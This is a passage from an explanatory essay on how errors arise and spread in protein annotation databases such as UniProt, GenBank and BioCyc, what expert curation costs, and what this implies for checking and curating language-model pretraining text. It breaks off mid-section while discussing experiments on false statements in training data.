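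From this the researchers inferred that at least 78% of the class is misannotated. That figure is the share of all 1,058 sequences that lack the domain, so it depends on the untested sequences resembling the 41 tested in the laboratory. The researchers also did not check whether the inactive proteins had folded correctly, and some may not have. Even so, most sequences in the class shared less than 25% of their amino acids with any confirmed member, too little to justify copying a precise function.

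In the 2009 study, only 3% of all sequences had no connection to the right superfamily, but in this class that was the main problem. One possible cause is an old experimental mistake. Biochemists first described one of the other enzymes as an oxidase, and similar sequences may have received the same label.

Curated rules did better on these sequences, though not well. When Rembeza and Engqvist ran them through HAMAP, one of the rule collections that make up UniRule, it assigned many of the misannotated proteins to the function that the experiments supported. But it gave the same label to some proteins that acted on a different substance, and it identified none of the genuine oxidases. It made no prediction for about a quarter of the sequences.

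This one class is probably much worse than average. Across all of BRENDA, 17.8% of sequences shared less than 25% of their amino acids with the nearest characterised enzyme in their class. The share was 54.7% for lipases and 10.2% for cutinases. The labels on these sequences are suspect but not proven wrong, since unrelated enzymes can catalyse the same reaction and BRENDA may lack a record of some experiments.

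### What curators changed in ten bacterial genomes

BioCyc is a collection of databases on genomes and metabolism that start from automatically annotated genomes. Curators then revise some of the databases using published experiments. In August 2026 Caspi, Karp and colleagues compared the protein names in ten bacterial genomes before and after curation. Curators had changed 6,753 of the 26,126 names, and the average share changed per genome was 25.6%.

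Many changes affected only the style of a name, such as the change from "APC family permease" to "putative transporter, APC family". To separate these from changes in meaning, curators examined 1,907 of the new names, about 200 for most genomes. On average, 53% were functionally informative. If that rate holds for all the changed names, about 13% of the proteins in a genome received an informative change. The share ranged from 5.3% in *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, which another laboratory had already curated, to 22.7% in *Staphylococcus aureus*.

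An informative change is not always a correction, as examples from the study show:

| Type of change | Before curation | After curation |
|---|---|---|
| Function added | hypothetical protein | peptide pheromone SHP1518 |
| Function made more specific | MFS transporter | nicotinamide transporter |
| Function replaced | laminin-binding surface protein | Zn²⁺-binding lipoprotein |
| Function made more general | malonate permease | putative transporter |

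The original names in the first two rows were incomplete but not false, while those in the last two were wrong or went beyond the evidence. Caspi and colleagues do not report how many changes were of each type. For the bacterium *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*, the study lists nine examples of informative changes. Seven add a function or make one more specific, and two replace a wrong one. These examples are not a random sample, but they suggest that curators spend much of their effort adding missing knowledge.

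Caspi and colleagues nevertheless treat the rate of informative changes as a minimum for misannotation. On that basis, a researcher who picks ten genes has a 77% chance of including at least one with a wrong function:

1 − (1 − 0.135)¹⁰ ≈ 0.77

The calculation is correct only if "hypothetical protein" counts as a wrong function. But curators could revise only proteins that someone had published on, so they missed mistakes in unstudied proteins. The study therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of false annotations.

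### Why automatic annotations tend to be too specific

Swiss-Prot's curators err mostly by leaving things out, but when software makes a false statement, the statement is usually too specific. This happens because the software copies a protein's whole description to any protein whose similarity score passes a threshold. The score measures how closely the two proteins are related, but a distant relative that passes gets the same precise description as a close one.

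The 85% figure doesn't account for omissions, because Schnoes and colleagues examined only entries that already named a specific function. BioCyc's results show that automatic annotation leaves out a great deal too. But the contrast with expert curation also appears in a study that did count omissions. Artamonova and colleagues found that omissions made up a much larger share of the errors in the expert-curated Swiss-Prot than in the software-annotated PEDANT.

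Similarity searches can also favour mistakes about where a gene begins and ends. Software has to find these boundaries before it can annotate a protein, and it sometimes joins neighbouring genes into one. Bachler, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Chimeric mis-annotations of genes remain pervasive in eukaryotic non-model organisms*, confirmed 605 such cases in 30 recently annotated animal and plant genomes, a small fraction of all the genes in those genomes. But a joined gene produces a longer sequence, which often scores higher in a search than the correct, shorter one, so later software is more likely to use it as evidence.

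Errors like these are systematic, so comparing more entries does not remove them. If errors were random, ten entries on closely related proteins would contain different mistakes, and the most common answer would probably be right. When all ten depend on the same rule or source, they can all contain the same mistake. Pretraining data has the same problem when web pages copy from one another, because a quality filter that uses agreement as a sign of accuracy would keep a widely copied error. A filter that scores detailed, confident writing highly could even rank an overprediction above a correct but vaguer statement.

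Schnoes and colleagues recommend naming a function only as precisely as the evidence allows, with a separate threshold for each family. Some automatic annotation already stops at a general name. In a filtered set of TrEMBL proteins named glutathione transferase, 15,061 had a specific class and 64,207 did not. Using a general name avoids many false statements, but it doesn't tell biologists the exact reaction when they need to know it.

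## How one wrong annotation spreads through copying

Annotation software usually copies its annotations from other entries, and later software can copy them again. If the original is wrong, the mistake can pass from protein to protein until nobody can tell where it began. Biologists call this a chain of misannotation.

Most of the text in TrEMBL is copied. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, split the written comments in UniProtKB into sentences and counted them. TrEMBL's 2012 release held about 26.7 million sentences but only 8,131 distinct ones, so the average sentence appeared more than 3,000 times. In Swiss-Prot, the average sentence appeared in about nine entries. Some sentences remained in other entries after disappearing from the ones where they first appeared. Bell and colleagues examined a sample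 of these sentences and judged some to be wrong and others inconsistent.

### A simple model of copied errors

Percolation is the gradual spread of errors through a database. Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005) studied it in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* by extending a 2002 probabilistic theory from a simple database to one with several levels. According to Bell and colleagues, modelling studies of annotation errors conclude that accuracy declines as a database grows.

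A simplified model, not taken from those papers, shows why. Suppose a database starts with n₀ entries, and a share e₀ of them are wrong. Each new entry copies a random existing one, including any error. If the existing entry is correct, copying introduces an error with probability p. Nobody corrects any errors.

A new entry is then correct only if it copies a correct entry and adds no error. If C of the n existing entries are correct, the chance of this is (1 − p) × C/n. The number of correct entries therefore grows in proportion to n^(1 − p), more slowly than the database itself, and dividing by n gives:

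correct share = (1 − e₀) × (n/n₀)^(−p)

If 1% of the original entries are wrong (e₀) and each copying step has a 5% risk of introducing an error (p), about 12% of entries are wrong after the database has grown tenfold, 21% after a hundredfold and 30% after a thousandfold. By then the average entry is about seven copying steps from an original, and a 5% risk at each step leaves roughly 70% of the copies correct.

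If the software copied only from the original entries, every copy would be one step from its source. With the same p, the error rate would then stay just under 6% however large the database became.

Experts can also keep adding verified entries. If they verify a share c of the new entries, always correctly, and the rest still copy at random, the error rate eventually settles at:

long-run error = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + c)

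The table uses the same starting values, e₀ = 1% and p = 5%.

| Share of new entries that experts verify | Wrong after thousandfold growth | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 100% |
| 1% | 29% | 83% |
| 5% | 24% | 49% |
| 10% | 20% | 31% |
| 20% | 14% | 17% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |

Verifying 1% of new entries hardly helps if software keeps copying annotations from random entries. Restricting the software to copying from verified entries helps far more, and it requires no extra curators, only a label on those entries. This matters because verified entries are scarce. According to a count that Pop and colleagues cite, only about 7,000 of the 214,000 UniProt proteins with a unique enzyme number in 2017 had experimental evidence for that number. Systems such as UniRule and ARBA, which rely on expertly annotated entries, are closer to copying from verified sources than to copying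 at random.

The model is simplified. Real software copies annotations from similar proteins, so errors are concentrated in some protein families. Curators correct some entries, and p varies with the method. The model assumes that verified entries are always right, but one well-documented chain of misannotation began in Swiss-Prot.

### Ureidoglycolate lyase

Many organisms produce a small molecule called ureidoglycolate when they break down purines, which are components of DNA. One enzyme splits ureidoglycolate and releases urea, while a different enzyme releases ammonia. In the 1980s, biologists identified a yeast gene, *DAL3*, for the urea-releasing enzyme. They called the enzyme "ureidoglycolate hydrolase", which was then another name for it.

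Other researchers later discovered the ammonia-releasing enzyme in soybeans. In 1992 the Enzyme Commission, which assigns enzymes their official names and numbers, named it "ureidoglycolate hydrolase" too. Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013), in *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, traced what happened next.

The 1991 paper on the *DAL3* sequence used the old name and didn't state the reaction, so a Swiss-Prot curator inferred it from the name. The yeast protein's entry appeared in October 1993 with the number and reaction of the ammonia-releasing enzyme. Software then copied the mistake to thousands of related genes.

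Experiments on *allA*, the related gene in *E. coli*, did not expose the error because the researchers measured glyoxylate, which both reactions produce, and so could not tell the two enzymes apart. In 2000 Swiss-Prot's entry for the *E. coli* protein repeated the wrong reaction. Another group then worked out the protein's three-dimensional structure and published it with the reaction listed in the databases. Databases later used the structure as evidence for the reaction, though the paper had only repeated a curator's guess.

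Percudani and colleagues mixed the *E. coli* protein with ureidoglycolate and detected no ammonia until they added urease, an enzyme that breaks down urea, so the protein was releasing urea. An earlier experiment had already shown this, and several other papers had described the reaction correctly, yet the error had lasted about 20 years and 90 database releases. Percudani and colleagues suspect it lasted partly because nobody had submitted a sequence record with the correct reaction. They submitted one to GenBank and reported the error to UniProt.

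Meanwhile, the mistake had affected medical research. A study of a fungus that causes life-threatening lung disease had proposed that the fungus's version of the enzyme helps it attack the lungs by producing ammonia. Percudani and colleagues argue that the study's results need reinterpreting, because the enzyme should release urea instead.

This error began in expert curation, but the curators of MetaCyc, a database of metabolic pathways, had assigned both enzymes correctly. Percudani and colleagues credit this to careful reading of the literature. Still, an expert's mistake can do more damage than a program's, because other databases treat the expert's entry as a standard.

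### IMP dehydrogenase and a soybean protein

Cells need the enzyme IMP dehydrogenase to make guanine, one of the four bases in DNA. Most versions of it contain a section that carries out the reaction and a pair of sections called CBS domains, which also occur in unrelated proteins. In *Protein family classification and functional annotation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2003) found at least 18 proteins that had wrongly received the enzyme's name or a related one, apparently because they matched its CBS domains. The four they show in detail lack the section that carries out the reaction.

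Three of those four came from the microbe *Archaeoglobus fulgidus*. The KEGG database relied on their names when it placed IMP dehydrogenase on its map of how the microbe processes purines. Wu and colleagues searched the whole genome and found no sign of the enzyme. The copied names had led to a false claim about the organism's chemistry, and the map did not show that the claim was based on a partial match.

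Partial matches can also link proteins that have nothing in common. Wu and colleagues describe an enzyme with two domains that carry out different reactions. Some related proteins have only one of these domains, and one with only the second was named for the first domain's reaction, probably because someone had compared it with a two-domain relative and copied the wrong half of the description.

The soybean protein that Swiss-Prot wrongly listed as glyoxalase I had the same wrong name in NR. The paper that reported its true function had also identified the real glyoxalase I, which comes from a different soybean gene. Schnoes and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to correct an error across databases that do not properly record the sources of their annotations.

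### Errors in NR from 1993 to 2005

Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the NR entries for their 37 enzyme families by year of submission. Almost none of the sequences from 1993 were misannotated, but about 40% of those from 2005 were. The number of new sequences rose too, but that alone would not change the percentage.

Copying probably explains part of the rise. When the researchers mapped similar sequences year by year, they often saw a single misannotated protein early on and a cluster of close relatives with the same wrong label later. For example, one protein wrongly named "mandelate racemase" closely matched 11 others with that name. NR's records do not show how each sequence got its annotation, so the researchers could not confirm that the labels were copied.

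The simplified model can reproduce an increase of this size. *Terminating contamination* (Steinegger and Salzberg, 2020) reports that GenBank has doubled roughly every 18 months, which would mean 256-fold growth over 12 years. If the 37 families grew at the same pace and 1% of the first entries were wrong, a fresh error rate p of just under 8% would make 40% of the newest entries wrong. But annotation methods also changed over those years, and a rising p could produce the same curve with less copying.

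Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked a random sample of 111 misannotated NR sequences and found that 96% still had the same wrong functional annotation. Three had been corrected, and one no longer had a functional annotation.

### Why wrong entries stay

Because GenBank is an archive, only the submitter can change a record's annotation, so anyone else who finds a mistake has to persuade the submitter to fix it. *How Trustworthy Are the Genomic Sequences of SARS-CoV-2 in GenBank?* describes several coronavirus genomes from mink farms that were labeled with the European mink as the host, although farmed mink are American mink. One submitter agreed in September 2021 to correct the error, but it was still there in August 2024.

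Knowledgebases can correct errors faster because their staff control the annotations. By 2002 the Protein Information Resource had corrected all the false IMP dehydrogenase annotations in its own database, and Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL had corrected some. All the false annotations remained in GenPept, which takes its protein names directly from GenBank, and in RefSeq, a reference collection that GenBank's host runs and is free to correct.

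Correcting one entry does not correct its copies. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) followed up a spelling mistake, "Putaitve" for "Putative", that an earlier study had found in 99 protein records. The proteins are related, so software had almost certainly copied the misspelling from one record to the next. Many of the earliest records now have the right spelling, but 83 GenBank records and 46 RefSeq records still contain the mistake. Unlike this misspelling, a plausible but false function is harmful and hard to search for.

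To correct the copies, someone would need to know what each one came from. Goudey and colleagues checked 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found structured information about the source of the annotation in 73% of them. In 10% of those, the source record had since been removed from the database or merged with another. Nobody has updated these nine million annotations to match the change, but they aren't necessarily wrong, since a database may remove a record simply because it duplicates another. Annotation software often calculates a confidence score for a prediction, but databases rarely store the score, so the next program treats an uncertain guess as a fact.

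Goudey and colleagues propose treating all the databases as one network. Each record is a point, and a link joins two records if they are similar, if information was copied from one to the other, or if they describe the same molecule in different databases. Software can then look for a record that disagrees with its neighbours, such as a sequence labelled human among near-identical sequences from a worm. Existing methods usually flag a label only if it is rare among its neighbours, in some cases as rare as 1%, so an error that software has copied often enough no longer stands out. Extra links, for example to an independently curated database, could help in such cases.

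A wrong entry can make a correct one look mistaken. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a classification program that disagreed with Swiss-Prot about one protein. The program had relied on a similar protein annotated with the wrong enzyme number. After its developers checked the original publication and corrected that number, the program agreed with Swiss-Prot. If they had trusted the program, they would have replaced a correct annotation with a false one.

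### Contaminated genomes

DNA from the wrong species also gets into databases. It may come from laboratory chemicals, people who handle the samples or microbes living on the organism. Steinegger and Salzberg compared sequences across distant groups of organisms and found 2,161,746 contaminated sequences in GenBank (0.54% of entries) and 114,035 in RefSeq (0.34%). Even the reference genome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* contained about 4,000 bases of *E. coli* DNA. Software can use such fragments to predict proteins that don't exist. For example, 185 nearly identical "proteins" listed in very different bacteria came from DNA that matched the sheep genome. Such similarity across different bacteria would normally suggest that a protein has an important and ancient function.

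Schnoes and colleagues found that misannotation increased over time, but contamination has not. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contaminated share of bases in GenBank genomes held steady between 2017 and 2023, and was 0.16% in April 2023. This fits the model, because most contamination enters with new samples rather than through copying, and a constant rate of new errors produces a constant share. Contamination is also easier to remove, since a program can often recognise foreign DNA by comparing sequences, without a new experiment. After screening, contamination fell to 0.01% of bases in RefSeq, though *ParaRef* describes it as still pervasive in less carefully curated groups such as parasites.

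### How much harm the errors have done

Although many errors are in circulation, Pop and colleagues conclude that their effect on computational biology "appears to have been limited". They suggest that errors may cancel each other out, that the volume of data may dilute their effect, or that careful analysis and follow-up experiments may catch them.

Copied errors usually don't cancel out or get outweighed as a database grows, because copies add entries but no new evidence. Experiments are a better safeguard. A biochemist who orders a protein because of its database name learns that the name is wrong when the expected reaction doesn't happen. But the experiment costs money, and Pop and colleagues point out that it takes scarce resources away from other research. They also warn that researchers may underestimate the harm because few have tried to measure database errors systematically.

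Their conclusion is plausible for scientists who test an annotation before relying on it. It is less reassuring when nobody tests the annotation, as with the KEGG map or the experiments on the lung fungus. Training a language model is more like those cases, because nobody tests a false statement before the model learns from it.

### Models that learn from other models' text

Language models can also become part of a copying chain when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. Pop and colleagues cite early experiments on model collapse, in which repeated training on a model's own output made later models worse, partly because the output became more uniform.

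Keeping the original data can limit the damage when models are trained on other models' output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of models. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, the models kept getting worse. When the output was added to the original data and all earlier output, any decline stayed within a limit.

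Protein databases also keep their original entries, yet errors still accumulate in the simplified model because each copied annotation comes from a single entry and inherits any mistake in it. A language model instead learns from all its documents at once, so the random errors of earlier models can partly average out as long as the original text remains. Keeping that text can therefore prevent much of the general decline, but averaging does not remove an error that most of the documents share.

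Keeping original and generated material apart also requires labels. The Protein Data Bank's US portal now contains five times as many structures predicted by the AI program AlphaFold as experimental ones. InterPro prominently labels protein family summaries written by language models. Pop and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no software could identify computer-generated data in biological databases, so the databases rely on submitters to declare it. Web pages rarely carry such a declaration, so a developer who wants to preserve a body of human writing may have to select text by its collection date.

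## What expert curation costs and what it leaves out

Errors spread more slowly when experts verify more of a database's new entries, but this verification costs money. In 2015, administrators at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds many biological databases, wrote that they were worried about the cost of curation. They gave no figure, so Peter Karp, whose group at SRI International works on the EcoCyc database, calculated one for EcoCyc.

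### The price of curating one paper

Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, divided EcoCyc's spending on curation by the number of papers its curators had added. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of publications cited in the database rose from 21,448 to 31,054, an increase of 9,606. Curation cost $2.1 million over those five years:

$2,100,000 / 9,606 ≈ $219 per paper

The $2.1 million includes the cost of managing the curators. Some curators also did other work, so Karp counted only the time they spent curating, which ranged from 80 to 100% of their working time. He left out the website, software development, quality assurance, outreach and research, reasoning that a database would still need most of these if volunteers or text-mining software replaced its curators.

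Staffing also kept the figure down, because two of the curators worked in Mexico and Australia, where NIH pays much lower overheads than in the United States. Karp estimates that each paper would have cost about $320 if everyone had worked at a US university. On the other hand, EcoCyc's curators do unusually detailed work. They write short reviews of genes and pathways and can fill in any of 350 database fields.

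Karp compares the $219 with the $1,500 to $3,500 that journals charge to publish an open-access paper, and the roughly $250,000 in NIH grant money spent per paper produced. Curation adds less than 0.1% to the cost of the research. That is a strong argument for a funder that has already paid for the experiment and wants people to use the result, but a weaker one for a language model developer, who did not pay for the research.

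### What UniProt costs and what its users save

Running a whole database costs much more than curating its papers. *The Socio-Economic Value of UniProt* (2025), a summary by the economic research institute CSIL, puts UniProt's average annual cost at €14.6 million, about 70% of it for staff. The average covers 2017 to 2023 and includes the time users spend sending in contributions (Catalano, Correia and colleagues, *A cost benefit analysis framework for Open Science*, 2025).

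Swiss-Prot fully curates 8,000 to 10,000 papers a year, so UniProt's budget works out to roughly €1,500 to €1,800 per paper. This is at least seven times Karp's figure, but the budget also pays for TrEMBL, the software and the website, so the cost of curating a paper for Swiss-Prot probably lies between the two.

CSIL's economists estimate that UniProt saves its users €373 million to €565 million a year, or 26 to 39 times what it costs. They used a survey, interviews and focus groups to value the time and money that researchers would otherwise spend obtaining or reproducing the data. EMBL-EBI's *Measuring the value and impact of UniProt* reports that the average user gains between €3,513 and €5,475 a year. UniProt also reports a saving of 219 hours per user, which would value an hour at €25 in the higher estimate.

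Dividing the total savings by the gain per user gives a little over 100,000 users, far fewer than the nine million visitors UniProt counts each year, so the economists did not credit every casual visitor with a large saving. The hours saved are harder to verify because researchers had to guess how they would manage without a database they use every week. ELIXIR, a European network that includes two of UniProt's three partners, also took part in the study.

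Benefit ratios of this kind vary widely. An older survey of EMBL-EBI's databases, which Poux and colleagues cite, put the benefits at more than 20 times the institute's operating cost. According to EMBL-EBI, a newer study by the consultancy Frontier Economics put them at 108 times. Use of the databases may have grown in between, but the estimates differ fivefold, so any single ratio is best treated as a rough guide.

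CSIL's economists compared UniProt with having no UniProt at all, so they estimated the value of the whole service, including its automatic annotation. They did not estimate the value of curation alone, which is what users would lose if UniProt kept its software but dismissed its curators.

### Who pays

A curated database can save its users a great deal and still lack funding, because they don't pay for it. In 1996 Swiss-Prot had around 100,000 users and nearly closed for lack of money, according to the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which grew out of that crisis. From 1998 to 2004, companies paid an annual fee and academics used the database for free. An NIH grant then made it free for everyone.

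Gabella, Durinx and Appel (2018), in *Funding knowledgebases*, argue that research grants suit databases badly. Most grants last three to five years and reward novelty, so databases compete for money with research projects that could not run without them. Their staff also add new features to win the next grant, which raises costs. In a survey from the start of the century, 68% of 153 databases had only one to five years of funding left. Fifteen years later, 76% were no longer maintained. Gabella and colleagues propose that funders set aside a fixed share of their research grants for databases, and estimate that less than 1% of life-science grant money would support the core databases worldwide.

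US funding became less secure in 2025. The Trump administration froze more than $2.2 billion in federal funds for Harvard University that May, including the grant behind FlyBase, the main database for fruit-fly research. Eight staff members, at least two of them curators, lost their jobs, according to Briefly's *Model organism databases face budget cuts and closures*. Imker (2026), in *Sustainability during instability*, studied nine long-lived databases that had received US federal money. Some had already lost support abruptly, and competition for the remaining money had increased. Staff also expected the databases to lose specialist knowledge, which a later grant can't quickly replace.

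UniProt depends partly on the same source. HigherGov, a website that tracks US government awards, lists $48.0 million from NIH since September 2014, or about $4.1 million a year, under a grant due to end on 31 May 2026. Allueva y Álava reported that the European Commission allocated €30 million to UniProt in October 2026, enough to cover about two years at the average cost CSIL calculated. The money came from a package for databases whose funding is often fragmented and short-term, according to The Brussels Times' *EU invests €65m to bolster key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities* (2026).

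### Can curators keep up?

Some critics think expert curation would fall behind even with secure funding. In *Manual curation is not sufficient for annotation of genomic databases*, Baumgartner, Cohen and colleagues (2007) borrowed a graph from software engineering that compares the faults found in a program with the faults fixed, and applied it to missing annotations in two large databases. At the rate they observed, curators would take far too long to finish annotating even the most important model organisms, the species biologists study most, and would never finish all the others.

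Poux and colleagues were more hopeful. PubMed gains more than a million papers a year, but of 500 papers they drew at random, only ten deserved full curation in Swiss-Prot. They estimated that at most 2 to 3% of new papers are relevant, or 20,000 to 25,000 a year, and that curators capture 35 to 45% of these. They thought curators could cover most of the rest with a "reasonable increase in funding." At Karp's two prices, another 13,000 papers a year would cost $2.8 million to $4.2 million.

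That estimate rests on only ten papers, so the 95% confidence interval for the relevant share is wide, from about 1.1% to 3.6%, or 11,000 to 36,000 papers in every million. If curators add 9,000 a year, they could be capturing anywhere from a quarter to four-fifths of the relevant literature.

Their pace does not seem to have increased since. Swiss-Prot drew on 306,849 references in October 2025 (UniProt, 2025) and 314,855 in November 2026, a net gain of about 8,000 in just under 13 months.

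Both sides can be right, because Poux and colleagues measured how far curators had got through the literature, while Baumgartner and colleagues measured how far they had got through the proteins. In January 2026, Swiss-Prot made up only 0.28% of UniProtKB's 203.1 million entries. UniProt's sequence archive, UniParc, held 1.05 billion entries, about 1,800 for every one in Swiss-Prot. Curators could read every relevant paper and still leave nearly all of these proteins unreviewed, because nobody has studied them in a laboratory.

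Curators of whole genomes face the same limit. Curating one bacterial genome for BioCyc takes one person between two weeks and three months, according to Caspi, Karp and colleagues, and laboratories have sequenced more than 100,000 bacterial genomes. Even at two weeks each, curating them all would take one person about 4,000 years, and most of the genomes would have little published research for a curator to read.

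Swiss-Prot's curators can keep up with even part of the literature only because their subject is narrow. A developer of a general-purpose language model also wants text on law, cooking and football, so a curator of pretraining text could not set aside 97% of the material as irrelevant.

### Species and languages that curators rarely reach

Curators focus on proteins described in published papers, and biologists concentrate on a few organisms. According to Expasy, Swiss-Prot covers 14,947 species, but the top 20 supply 21.4% of its entries. Human proteins account for 20,429 entries, while 6,083 species have only one entry each. Of the species covered, 63% have three or fewer.

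A single popular laboratory species can account for much of the database's coverage of a whole branch of life. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* accounts for 83% of the entries for nematodes, a group that also includes many parasites. Thale cress, a small weed that plant scientists use as a model, supplies 39% of the entries for green plants. Insects make up only about 2% of the database, and more than a third of their entries come from one fruit fly species.

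Expasy's species count understates this concentration because it lists strains of the same bacterium separately. Its table of the 250 best-represented organisms has 22 rows for *E. coli*, with about 23,100 entries in total, more than there are for humans.

Poux and colleagues report that Swiss-Prot includes all human protein-coding genes and that its curators have already used more than half of the relevant papers on human proteins. But they acknowledge that the curators lack the resources to actively curate organisms with small research communities. Curators also leave out papers that are not in English, which make up more than 15% of PubMed, even when the subject fits.

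Research effort is a reasonable guide to where curation is possible, and often to where it is useful, since many people look up human proteins. But it is a poor guide to where automatic annotation goes wrong, because software has to annotate obscure organisms by copying descriptions from distant relatives, and those copies are the least reliable. A similar policy for training text would probably give the most expert attention to popular subjects in English, for which the data already contains many independent accounts, and the least to small languages and specialist subjects, for which one bad page can be a large part of the data.

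### UniProt's cut to reference proteomes

Laboratories often sequence the same species many times, so UniProtKB accumulated large numbers of similar proteomes (the full sets of proteins that genomes encode). In 2025 UniProt decided to keep mainly reference proteomes, which it selects to represent each species. This changed the database much more than the few thousand papers that curators were adding each year, and UniProt did it without checking individual claims.

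UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) describes how UniProt selects proteomes. Its software filters out proteomes that are low-quality, come from contaminated genomes, or belong to species without a formal scientific name. Within each species, it clusters similar proteins, then groups proteomes that share at least half of these clusters. It picks one or a few proteomes that cover as much of the species' protein diversity as possible, with priority given to the most complete. Curators can add others by hand, such as those of model organisms.

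Swiss-Prot entries stay in the database whether or not they belong to a reference proteome, and so do unreviewed entries with experimental Gene Ontology annotations or important data such as a three-dimensional structure. UniProt expected to cover 34% more species with 43% fewer proteins.

UniProt planned to shrink its database from about 253 million entries to about 141 million by the second release of 2026, according to *UniProt Updates* (2025), a notice from the Enzyme Function Initiative to users of its enzyme-analysis tools. UniProt had first aimed to finish with the January release, but the database still had 203.1 million entries that month. About 50 million had been removed, and about 62 million were left to remove in the spring.

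None of the selection rules test whether an annotation is true. If software has assigned the wrong function to a protein in a reference proteome, the error stays. A correct annotation in a rejected proteome is removed from UniProtKB unless an exception applies, although the sequence remains in UniParc. If UniProtKB had 141 million entries in total, Swiss-Prot's share would rise from 0.28% to 0.41%, but only because there would be fewer unreviewed entries.

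With the cut, the database covers more species, but the Enzyme Function Initiative expects it to cover a narrower range of protein functions. The Initiative plans to put the removed proteins back into its own copy because its users look for unusual enzymes among close relatives.

Developers of language models make a similar selection when they remove near-duplicate pages and damaged text. This can give a corpus more variety for its size and may remove many copies of a false claim. But it is as likely to keep a false page as a true one if both are original and well formatted.

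### The cost of checking a training corpus

We can use Karp's figure of $219 per article to roughly estimate what expert curation of pretraining text would cost. Suppose a corpus has 15 trillion tokens, less than half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3, and a research article has about 10,000 tokens. The corpus is then as long as 1.5 billion articles, and curating it would cost about $330 billion.

Curating the 314,855 papers behind Swiss-Prot at the same price per paper would cost about $69 million. The papers would contain about 3.1 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the corpus.

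A developer doesn't need full curation to decide whether to keep a document. Swiss-Prot's curators look at 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year to find the 8,000 to 10,000 they curate, and an abstract is usually enough to rule a paper out. If Karp's price for 9,000 curated papers also pays for looking at 60,000, the cost is about $33 for each paper they look at. The table uses this lower price too.

| What experts check | Number of articles | Price each | Total |
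|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus, at US rates | 1.5 billion | $320 | $480 billion |
| Whole corpus, at EcoCyc's actual cost | 1.5 billion | $219 | $330 billion |
| Whole corpus, mostly quick decisions | 1.5 billion | $33 | $50 billion |
| The papers behind Swiss-Prot | 314,855 | $219 | $69 million |

The $33 price is probably too low for judging accuracy. Curators can discard most papers quickly because the subject is wrong, but finding a false statement in a relevant paper takes careful reading. The supply of experts would also run out before the money did. If about 70 curators handle 9,000 papers a year, each handles about 130. At that rate, 1.5 billion articles would take nearly 12 million working years.

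Other assumptions could raise or lower the totals. A recipe is quicker to check than a biochemistry paper, but a forum post may cite nothing that an expert could check it against. Much of the corpus is fiction, opinion and conversation, for which the EcoCyc procedure makes no sense. The $69 million also leaves out the software and staff needed to keep the collection up to date. Even so, checking everything would be nearly 5,000 times as large a job as checking a collection like Swiss-Prot's. Machines would have to do most of the reading to cover the whole corpus, but a developer could afford to have experts read a small part of it.

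The 0.02% is a share of tokens and does not measure influence. A developer can repeat a checked collection several times during training, or use it to test a quality filter. Training experiments are needed to find out how much difference such a small collection makes, because this can't be determined from the price of curation.

### Choosing what experts should check

Curators with a limited budget can find more suitable papers by choosing where to look. Poux and colleagues classed 3.8% of papers drawn at random from PubMed as suitable for Swiss-Prot, compared with 13% of papers in 13 journals that the curators follow closely and 30% of papers found by searching for particular proteins. But a curator who always looks where the yield is highest will keep returning to well-studied subjects, so some of the budget should go to neglected ones.

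Experts could also judge sources instead of single documents. At $219 a document, reading 400 randomly chosen documents from each of 1,000 websites and publishers would cost about $88 million. If a tenth of a source's documents contained a serious error, the error rate in the sample would usually be within three percentage points of the true rate. The developer could then use the sample's error rate to decide how to treat every document from that source. A mistaken judgement would affect all of the source's documents, just as a mistaken UniProt annotation rule affects every entry it applies to.

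Text that other writers copy deserves experts' attention first. Correcting Swiss-Prot's mistaken yeast entry in 1993 could have prevented thousands of wrong copies. Writers on the web probably copy encyclopedias, textbooks and news agency reports in a similar way, so an expert who corrects one of these early may prevent errors in pages that no expert will have time to read.

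## How false statements in training text become false answers

A large corpus contains conflicting answers to many questions. Some web pages say that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and others explain that it often does. During training, the model divides its probability between the two versions. Experiments with contradictory text show that the split depends on how often each version appears and on whether the false answers agree with one another.

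### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an "imitative falsehood" as a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes that answer likely. People answered 94% of the test's questions truthfully, while the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully. Larger models generally did worse. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, for example, was 17% less truthful than a related model about one-fiftieth its size. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording, so the wording was probably not the problem. Larger models predict web text more accurately, including the myths in it.

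That trend ended once developers trained models further on human ratings. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the original. In 2023 it reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining alone, and that most of the improvement came from later training. GPT-4 had apparently learned during pretraining which claims are myths, but not to avoid repeating them. High TruthfulQA scores are now harder to interpret, because the questions have been on the web since 2021 and models may have memorised the answers.

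Famous misconceptions are also unusual errors because many web pages debunk them, whereas most false statements in a corpus have never been debunked.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

Nobody can count exactly how often a web-trained model saw each version of a claim. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on mathematics. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one wrong step-by-step solution. Both appeared equally often and in the same format. The errors were random in one version of the corpus, while in another a single false rule produced the same kind of mistake in every problem of a given type.

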